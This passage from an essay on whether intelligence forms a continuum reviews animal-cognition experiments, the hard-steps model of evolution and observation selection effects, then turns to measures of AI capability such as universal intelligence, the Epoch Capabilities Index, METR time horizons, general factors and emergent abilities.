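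Other results are mixed. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026), monkeys watched up to three targets appear and then looked at them again in the same order or in reverse. That takes some memory for order, although an animal could do it by going from the faintest memory trace to the strongest, or the reverse. In *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences* (Wen, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), macaques learned to choose five objects in a set order and to choose them in a different order when the background changed. Lind and colleagues wouldn't count this, because learning a sequence of one's own actions differs from remembering the order in which stimuli arrived.

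In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) taught two macaques and the bonobo Kanzi to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. They then replaced one of the shapes with an ambiguous blend of two. People who touch a rounded-and-squared blend in the rounded shape's place tend to classify it as rounded afterwards. The animals didn't, even though they had learned the order. The difference may simply be due to people naming the shapes to themselves, and three animals are too few to support firm conclusions about either species.

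### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed as a null hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. A goldfish that fails a test a monkey passes may have trouble seeing the stimuli or making the response, or may not want the food enough. Until researchers rule out such explanations, they haven't shown that the monkey is more intelligent. Macphail made an exception for humans because of language, so his position implies a single break in intelligence among vertebrates, between humans and the rest.

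Anyone who tested budgerigars only with pictures would underrate their ability to recognize patterns. In an earlier study, the birds learned to tell sound patterns of the form XYX from XXY, and five out of six could do it with sounds they had never heard. Watanabe and Tsuji tried the same patterns with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars failed the basic training after more than 10,000 trials, and none applied the pattern to new pictures. Eight of ten people learned the picture task, in 28.5 trials on average. Lind and Jon-And object that the birds in the sound study were rewarded for correct responses to the new sounds and so could have learned them during the test. Watanabe and Tsuji note that those birds chose correctly more often than chance from the first presentation.

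The weakness of Macphail's hypothesis is that researchers can never rule out every other explanation for an animal's failure, because there is always another reward or another way of presenting the task to try. Failing to prove a difference also doesn't show that goldfish and monkeys are equally intelligent, and it would be odd if brains that differ a thousandfold in their number of neurons all had the same intelligence. His hypothesis works better as a rule about evidence. A success is more informative than a failure, provided the controls are good, and a list of what animals "can't do" will tend to shrink.

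### Recent successes

The list of abilities thought to be unique to humans has been shrinking. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobo calls, with about 300 features of the situation noted for each. They inferred what each call meant from when bonobos used it, and found four combinations whose meaning depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of these, one call modified the meaning of the other rather than adding to it, which linguists had often treated as unique to language. But the combinations are short, and the study doesn't show what listeners understand by them.

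Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in the same year that chimpanzees revise their beliefs for good reasons. A chimpanzee got a clue about which of two boxes held food, chose a box, and then got a clue favouring the other one. It tended to switch if the second clue was stronger, for instance if it had only heard a rattle from the first box but then saw food in the second. Chimpanzees also took account of evidence that an earlier clue had been misleading. This suggests that they keep track of why they believe something, which is close to the reasoning about reasons that, according to some theories, only humans can do.

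In a test published in 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye also examined whether Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people using symbols, could follow pretence. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time. He usually chose real juice over pretend juice, so he wasn't simply confusing the two. Whether there is a barrier between animal and human cognition depends on what a bonobo's brain is capable of, and one animal can show that, even if his extraordinary upbringing means he can't show what bonobos normally do.

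These findings make a sharp divide between apes and humans harder to defend, at least for any single ability proposed so far, but a gap remains. A wild chimpanzee can crack nuts with a stone, but according to *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026), its tool use nests steps within steps no more deeply than simulated sequences in which each action depends only on recent ones. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) estimates that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind, compared with about seven for an adult human. This seems to be a difference of degree, but it could still have large effects.

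### Telling a steep slope from a break

Suppose one species remembers each item in a sequence 99% of the time and another 80% of the time, independently of the other items. The first species would recall a whole two-item sequence 98% of the time, and the second 64%. With ten items, the rates would fall to 90% and 11%. A researcher who tested only the longer sequences would think that one species could remember sequences and the other couldn't.

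A useful test has to vary the difficulty and track how performance falls in each species. If animals differ from humans only in degree, their results on easy versions should look like human results on hard ones, with the same kinds of error. If they differ in design, the kinds of error should differ too. In their reply to Reindl, Lind and colleagues suggest comparing how hard it is for an animal to tell AB from A, from BA and from B. These comparisons should get harder in that sequence for an animal that relies on fading traces, but should be about equally hard for one that remembers the order of the stimuli. This is a better test than counting trials until an animal passes, because poor motivation would probably make all three comparisons harder without changing their order of difficulty.

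The animals also need to show on other problems that they understand what the task requires, and to apply what they have learned to new stimuli before they can learn the answers from rewards. Testing related species with different numbers of neurons would also help. If scores rise steadily with neuron number among monkeys and apes, and extending that trend to the human neuron number gives the human score, the results would favour a continuum, whereas scores that level off among the apes would favour a barrier.

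Even a sudden rise in scores wouldn't be enough by itself to show that a brain has a new design. In the arbitrary version of the towel task, children did no better at ten than at three, but at eleven they did as well as children who had the causal version, and nobody thinks that the brain acquires a new design at eleven.

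## How hard evolution's steps were

Tests on living animals can show how far apart two minds are, but not how lucky evolution had to be to get from one to the other. That luck matters for forecasting AI. If wormlike animals give rise to minds like ours on most planets that have them, there are probably many routes to human cognition, and engineers have a fair chance of finding one. If this happens on only one such planet in a trillion, at least one step was very improbable, and evolution's success is less encouraging. The history of life is the obvious evidence to check, but we have only one such history, and we wouldn't be here to study it if it hadn't led to us.

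The debate is about hard steps. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet has available, so it never happens on most planets.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligent life took to appear on Earth is surprisingly close to the lifetime of the Sun. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all, so intelligent life appeared roughly halfway through. Carter found this surprising because he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and how fast a star uses up its fuel.

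*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes three possibilities Carter considered for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it usually takes far less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, that match is a coincidence, since the usual time could have been almost anything. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it has to evolve before the star dies, and will probably take a large part of the star's lifetime. Carter preferred this third possibility because it makes it unsurprising that we took a large part of the Sun's lifetime to evolve, and he concluded that minds like ours are very rare.

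Carter's argument assumes we have almost no idea beforehand how long intelligence takes to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains that his starting guess has to be spread so widely that little of the probability falls between one and ten billion years. A biologist with independent reasons to expect a few billion years wouldn't need any hard steps to explain the match.

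### Why hard steps look alike

Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years, once any earlier steps are in place. After t billion years, the chance that it has happened is about λt. For two hard steps, the chance would be λ₁t × λ₂t if the order didn't matter, but the steps are in the right order only half the time, which leaves λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, the chance is λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!, which grows as tⁿ. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 16 times the chance of completing them.

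Among planets that completed all n steps within their habitable time T, the share that had finished by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, because the λs cancel out. The timing on these planets therefore doesn't depend on how improbable the steps were, as long as all of them were hard. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson 2025) gives the expected time of the mth step as mT/(n + 1), so on average the steps divide T into n + 1 equal parts. Four hard steps in 5.7 billion years would come at 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years on average, though the times on any one planet could be very different.

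The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, showed that steps of unequal difficulty behave in much the same way. He illustrates the point with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. LessWrong's *Great Filter* quotes his averages for the rare attempts that succeed:

| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
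|---|---|---|
| First | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Second | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Third | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Fourth | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Fifth | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take nearly their usual times. The fourth and fifth take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that normally took a million years to open would take only 12 to 18 minutes in these attempts.

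The length of a stage in evolution is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, which undermines Brooks's argument from evolutionary dates. For the same reason, we can infer little from the short time since our split from chimpanzees about how hard the steps since then were.

### How many hard steps there is room for

The habitable time left after the last hard step is, on average, about as long as the gap between two hard steps, so it can be used to estimate roughly how many there were. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full 10 billion years. That would leave more than half the time still to come, which fits one hard step or at most two. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

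But the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and later models suggest that land plants, at least, will die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years. That would mean we arrived 70 to 80% of the way through the habitable period, which is consistent with more hard steps. Watson's (2008) best guess was four, and Hanson's simulations suggested four to seven, according to LessWrong.

In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analysed the timing of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. Mills and colleagues count only three steps, because the first complex cells already reproduced sexually. The "many powers of ten" depends heavily on the starting assumptions, because the dates of hard steps would look about the same whether the expected wait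 was a hundred billion years or a trillion.

In his 2025 paper, Watson lowers the estimated number of hard steps by allowing for delays. Bacteria that release oxygen evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. After complex cells appeared, more than a billion years passed before their descendants had changed the planet enough for large animals. If no further hard step could happen during these delays, which total Δ, the steps had to occur within the remaining T − Δ. The expected time of the last step becomes (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). With T at 5.7 billion years and humans arriving at 4.56 billion, the best fit is four steps if Δ is zero and 2.7 if Δ is 1.5 billion years. Watson therefore suggests two or three hard steps, including the emergence of humans.

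For AI, the steps that matter most are those between early animals and humans. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that four hard steps took 4.5 billion years, that the last was human intelligence, and that the other three were equally likely to fall anywhere in that time. If flies and humans shared an ancestor about 0.6 billion years ago, the expected number of those three steps since then is 3 × 0.6 / 4.5 = 0.4. The chance of none is 65%, of one 30%, and of two or more 5%. Watson's delays make little difference. With three steps in all and 1.5 billion years of delay before the first animals, the two steps before human intelligence are spread over 3 billion years, and the expected number is 2 × 0.6 / 3, again 0.4.

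The model therefore allows one or two hard steps between early animals and humans, counting human intelligence itself, but not a long series. If three of the breakthroughs on Bennett's list (simulation, modelling minds and speech) were all hard steps, our history would be one of the unlikely 5%. Assuming more hard steps overall doesn't make such a history much more likely, because a longer series usually finishes later. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did. The same formula gives about 1% for twenty steps and one in three billion for a hundred.

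*Two Types of Future Filters* allows even fewer recent steps. It assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years and infers that there has probably been no hard step in the last half billion, which would make even human intelligence an easy step. But if hard steps come about 1.5 billion years apart, the chance of one in any half billion years is still more than a quarter. Watson counts the emergence of humans as a hard step because he sees nothing fundamental that would have prevented a technological species from arising at any time in the last 500 million years.

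### Steps that the timing could hide

The limit of one or two assumes that a step is never lost once taken. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, drop this assumption. If an asteroid can wipe out the only animals that have made some advance, a planet completes all the steps mainly when the remaining ones follow quickly, before the next disaster. Hard steps can then come in clusters. If catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, the steps also come faster towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the growing complexity of the last 500 million years could reflect transitions that earlier work overlooked. Those transitions would fall in the period where someone who believes in several barriers would want to find them.

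Shulman and Bostrom had considered this objection earlier and thought its effect would be modest. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is p in each period, the chance of avoiding one for t periods is pᵗ, which favors quick histories. But slow histories allow more time for hard steps, and the chance of completing n of them grows as tⁿ. At plausible rates of catastrophe, they expect the second effect to cancel much of the first. The objection's strength therefore depends on how often disasters have erased a whole kind of organism, not just many species. Several mass extinctions have occurred in the five hundred million years that animals with brains have existed, but some animals with complex brains survived each one.

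Another kind of bad luck would not show up in the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most kinds can't develop into anything like a human brain, and whichever kind comes first takes over the available ways of life. Most planets would then get stuck with a poor kind. On the few that started with a good one, evolution would proceed at the usual pace. The model would miss this bad luck because it can only detect improbable steps that take a long time, and here the improbable event is a good kind evolving first, which need not take long.

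### Perhaps no step was hard

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard and that changes in the environment set the timing. Carter had rejected this kind of explanation because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Earth scientists can point to a lack of oxygen. The air had almost none for about the first half of the Earth's history, and the level didn't settle near today's until 400 to 420 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level. On these figures, humans could have lived here during only the last 9% or so of the planet's history, which would help explain why we seem to have arrived late.

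Anyone who accepts this proposal must also explain why the supposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. A likely step should happen repeatedly, and eyes, for example, evolved independently perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues give several possible explanations. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The first lineage to take it may have occupied the available ways of life, so that latecomers couldn't compete. Or it may have changed the planet so much that no other lineage could repeat the step, as when life filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

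The origin of photosynthesis in plants illustrates the first explanation. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and its descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long treated this event as unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned that the event happened twice.

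Mills and colleagues say they have formulated a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. Astronomers may be able to test it with telescopes. If no step was hard, oxygen should be common in the air of old Earth-like planets, whereas Watson expects it to be very rare because he thinks oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step. He adds that some non-biological reactions also produce oxygen, so astronomers should look for gases such as methane alongside it. These observations would be evidence about photosynthesis but wouldn't show whether brains like ours are rare.

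Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that the alternative leaves the spacing of the major steps unexplained. They come at roughly equal intervals, each about as long as the habitable time remaining, which he calls a remarkable coincidence unless the steps were hard. Mills and colleagues do find gaps averaging 0.84 billion years between the five most popular candidates, with about one billion years left. But this regularity is weaker support for hard steps than it appears. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average. With a handful of steps, the gaps in a single history should typically vary by nearly as much as their average length, but the gaps between these candidates vary by only a quarter to a half of it. Some researchers, including Hanson and Watson, have also used even spacing as a reason to accept a candidate.

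Little of this dispute is about brains. All eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compare include the origin of *Homo sapiens*, but only one has a separate step for animal intelligence. Most of the other candidates are events such as the origins of life, photosynthesis and complex cells. The environment explains less about the final stage, because the air had enough oxygen for humans hundreds of millions of years before they evolved.

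For that stage, Mills and colleagues argue that other animals have nearly all the abilities that seem to underlie technology, such as tool use, communication and learning from others. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our own species drove the others to extinction. The spread of these abilities among animals is good evidence that their beginnings evolve easily, but as with Darwin's "beginnings" of reason, the rest may still be difficult. Even so, a step that takes 400 million years on average isn't hard by the definition used here, since a planet may have ten times as long, so human intelligence could have been slow to evolve without being improbable.

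### What every observer finds

Moravec and others have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom show a gap in this argument by comparing two possible universes. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In the other, only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. In either universe, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we can't tell from that fact alone which universe we live in. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the observation.

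Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. If there are ten people, all of them are in those rooms, but if there are a thousand, only 1% are. You should therefore consider ten people 100 times as likely as a thousand. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are more people. That favors a thousand by 100 to 1, which brings the odds back to even.

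The Self-Indication Assumption almost rules out the view that intelligence was very hard to evolve, because a universe where it evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured very hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet heavily against it. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from little more than our own existence. Without the assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect hasn't distorted.

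Traits that our ancestors didn't need provide some evidence of how hard evolution's steps were. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on only 1% of planets with observers or that it evolves on all of them. Observers can exist without echolocation, so our existence didn't guarantee that we would find it on Earth. Finding it makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to complex brains that evolved outside the human lineage.

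### Brains that evolved separately

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. It was also our last common ancestor with flies, because octopuses are more closely related to flies than to us. From that ancestor, octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some tool use. They have about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in their arms, and nothing resembling a mammal's cortex.

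Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem comparable to great apes in several tests. If any of these abilities had required a hard step after the common ancestor, at least two lineages would have had to take it, and even one success would have been very lucky. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, is therefore strong evidence that such steps weren't hard.

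Behaviour could be similar for superficial reasons, so it helps to study the brains themselves. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. They reported in *Science* that neurons with similar jobs in birds and mammals form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain, which suggests that the two lineages evolved these circuits separately. Another paper in *Science* that year, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits partly from inherited types of neuron and partly from new ones.

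These cases also bear on the proposed transitions in brain architecture. Barron and colleagues assign vertebrates and octopuses the same type of brain, a laminated one with parallel systems. Their common ancestor had a far simpler nervous system, so this type presumably evolved at least twice. Lamination is therefore a poor candidate for a hard step, though it may still be a barrier, since a new design can be necessary without being improbable. Of the proposed transitions above the fly, only reflection, the ability to represent and reorganise one's own thinking, remains a possible hard step.

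Shulman and Bostrom caution that this evidence has limits. An octopus or a crow may think in a way that can't develop into human-level intelligence, just as a program that beats everyone at chess can't easily learn to do anything else. The common ancestor may also have had some rare, inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Mammals share far more inherited machinery with birds than with octopuses, so the octopus is better evidence that the ancestor had no such rare feature, though it can't rule one out.

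Shulman, in slides on the same subject, narrows the possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. It may be a hard step even from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the common ancestor of these animals may have had an unusually good basic design, which we find on Earth only because observers could not have evolved without it. The first possibility fits the continuum view best, and the second fits the late-barrier view. The third is a problem for both views, because flies and octopuses would also have the good design and we would have nothing to compare it with.

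No other species has reached human level, but this is only weak evidence for or against a late hard step. Humans occupy the niche of the dominant tool user, and all our closest relatives in the human lineage are gone. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet, even where the step is easy.

### Hard for mutation, easy for engineers

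Even a confirmed hard step might not matter to AI. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a leading candidate because it requires two linked systems for capturing light and a unique catalyst for splitting water, and only one group of bacteria has it. But people can split water with a battery, and engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry of living cells to build a computer. If the hard steps were the origins of life, photosynthesis and complex cells, they all came before the first brain, and AI researchers can skip them.

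Some obstacles in the evolution of brains may also have little to do with how hard it is to design a better brain. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within a year gains little from being able to learn for ten. Evolution can also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even if larger changes would produce a much better one. Engineers can supply the extra energy, protect a system while it learns, give it gradually harder problems and discard a design that has stopped improving.

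A step that was easy for evolution may also be hard for engineers. Legs evolved separately in insects and vertebrates, but engineers struggled for decades to make robots walk over rough ground. Natural selection could test vast numbers of animals in the real world, and an approach that works well with those resources may be useless to a laboratory without them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat it as a separate assumption, which needs its own support, that if evolution achieved something without great luck, engineers can too.

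Their dead-end scenario could have a parallel in AI research. The field could settle early on a kind of network that learns quickly and earns money but can't develop into human-level AI, and its success could draw funding away from the alternatives. Engineers have a better chance of escaping than an animal lineage, because they can start again with a different design.

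## Whether one scale can measure machine intelligence

If researchers had settled on a dead-end design, the obvious sign would be a slowdown in progress. Charts of overall AI progress mostly show fairly smooth curves, which fits the continuum view well. But the way progress is measured can produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

### A score for every possible agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent at all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

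Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to choose each action after any history of events.
- μ is an environment, a set of rules for what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
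- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher.

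The scale has no gaps because, for any two agents, a third could toss a biased coin at the start and then behave permanently like one or the other. If it copies the better agent with probability q, its score is q times the better score plus 1 − q times the worse one. An agent with a one per cent chance of behaving like a human, and otherwise behaving like a fly, therefore scores one per cent of the way from fly to human. But nobody could build it without already knowing how to build the human part. The scale is continuous because it averages scores, which has no bearing on whether engineers need a new design to get from fly to human.

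No computer can calculate the score. To find K(μ), you would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. No general method can distinguish these from slow programs that would eventually finish with the right answer. Researchers can only approximate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments.

The weights are also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translating program, but even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of a million. *Universal Intelligence* accepts that changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, though it says the effect should be small for very capable agents and simple languages. It also leaves open whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms,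 since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use the score to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, not as a literal measurement, so they don't need exact thresholds. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all of them. The score would rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms were ideal, but they expect real systems to be "jagged", far above people at some tasks and below them at others. They also report fairly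 broad agreement that today's methods lack ingredients needed for human-level AI, such as the ability to keep learning, though they expect many of these to come from current work. So someone can place intelligence on a continuum and still expect something like a barrier.

### Two scales in practical use

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Most are useful for only a year or two, because models score close to zero at first and close to 100% soon afterwards. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability.

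The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and one whose ability is one unit below should score 12%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that link them.

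Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each definition depends on the other, the method solves for both at once, much as chess ratings depend on opponents' ratings. The data don't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 on its medium setting. Since the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

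METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses a scale with more familiar units, the minutes and hours that tasks take people. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in 2025. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

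The formulas for the two scales are almost the same, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the index infers difficulty from how well models perform. METR's approach works only if tasks that take people longer are usually harder for machines. That assumption seems reasonable within software but would fail badly on a mixture of long division and folding laundry.

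Animals can't take the benchmarks or attempt the software tasks, so these curves can't show whether anything unusual happens between the intelligence of a fly and that of an ape.

### The shape of the curve

Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts a model's ability score into its time horizon. The horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the score before Epoch rescales it. This gives about four minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about three hours for GPT-5 on its high setting (C = 2.65).

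The ability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. By the formula, adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the same models show steady progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same increase in temperature, but no one has a scale that does this for capability. Two scales may therefore rank the models in the same order while only one shows progress speeding up.

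A bigger problem for the continuum view is that these curves combine models of different designs. The curves could stay smooth even if every design hit a barrier, as long as a better design replaced it soon enough.

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with models of different sizes trained in the same way. Within a family, ability rose by roughly 0.4 units for each tenfold increase in training computation. Allowing for this, they estimated that better algorithms alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the total increase. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. As with the transformer, the two sides can disagree about whether such improvements count as new designs.

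Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the speed of progress. In the best fit, ability rises by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, explain why progress after September 2024 was faster than the earlier trend predicted. If reasoning models are a new design, their effect appeared as faster progress rather than a jump in ability. But the fitted change came several months before the first of these models, and in simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

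### Why one number always comes out

The index gives each model a single ability value because its formula allows only one. Suppose model A scores 90% on coding tests and 10% on tests of interpreting images, and model B does the reverse. Suppose also that greater ability can never lower a score.

With two coding tests and one image test, the best fit ranks A above B. It matches the coding scores almost exactly but predicts 50% for both models on the image test, as if ability made no difference there. Replacing one coding test with another image test puts B above A. The method produces a clear ranking in both cases, and only its large errors on the one test of the other kind show that there were two abilities.

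Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false. They add that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight. In practice, the errors are moderate. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the remaining variation follows a pattern. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

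Test designers can also make abilities look more unified than they are. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Under this model, scores on any two questions should be positively correlated, so a question that breaks the pattern is more likely to be faulty. This is a sensible way to find errors such as a wrong answer key, but a good question about a separate ability could break the pattern too. If designers deleted every question that did, they would remove evidence of separate abilities and make the test fit a single scale better.

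### General factors in AI models

Some researchers have tested how many dimensions the scores have, instead of assuming one. In 2023 David Ilić analysed more than 1,200 language models and found that a single general factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores, far more than the 38% for mice mentioned earlier. The next year, he and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests and again found a general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

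Other studies have found more than one dimension. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted best. Ho and colleagues report that two dimensions explained most of the variation when Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed almost the same data as theirs. The first was close to the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

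So a single number captures much of how language models differ, but it is harder to say why. Among children aged two to twelve, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, so a statistical analysis would yield a general factor. But they are correlated because both increase with age, not because height improves vocabulary. Similarly, newer AI models usually have more computation, more data and better training, so their scores on all kinds of tests may rise together even if the underlying abilities have little to do with one another.

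The same problem affects the agreement between the index and the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. That is good evidence that the two scales measure something in common, but any two quantities that grow quickly over the same years will agree fairly well. A better test would compare models of the same age with similar amounts of training. If the models best at mathematics were also best at interpreting images and planning, a general ability would be a more convincing explanation.

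Even then, the result would apply only to language models, which have similar designs and learn from much the same text. It wouldn't justify putting a language model and a crow on one scale.

### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then improved sharply.

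Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring methods made these abilities appear emergent. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When the researchers scored GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, performance improved steadily with model size. They also made image networks seem to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsher scoring method.

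This can happen for the same reason that a modest difference in memory can look like a break between two species. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50:

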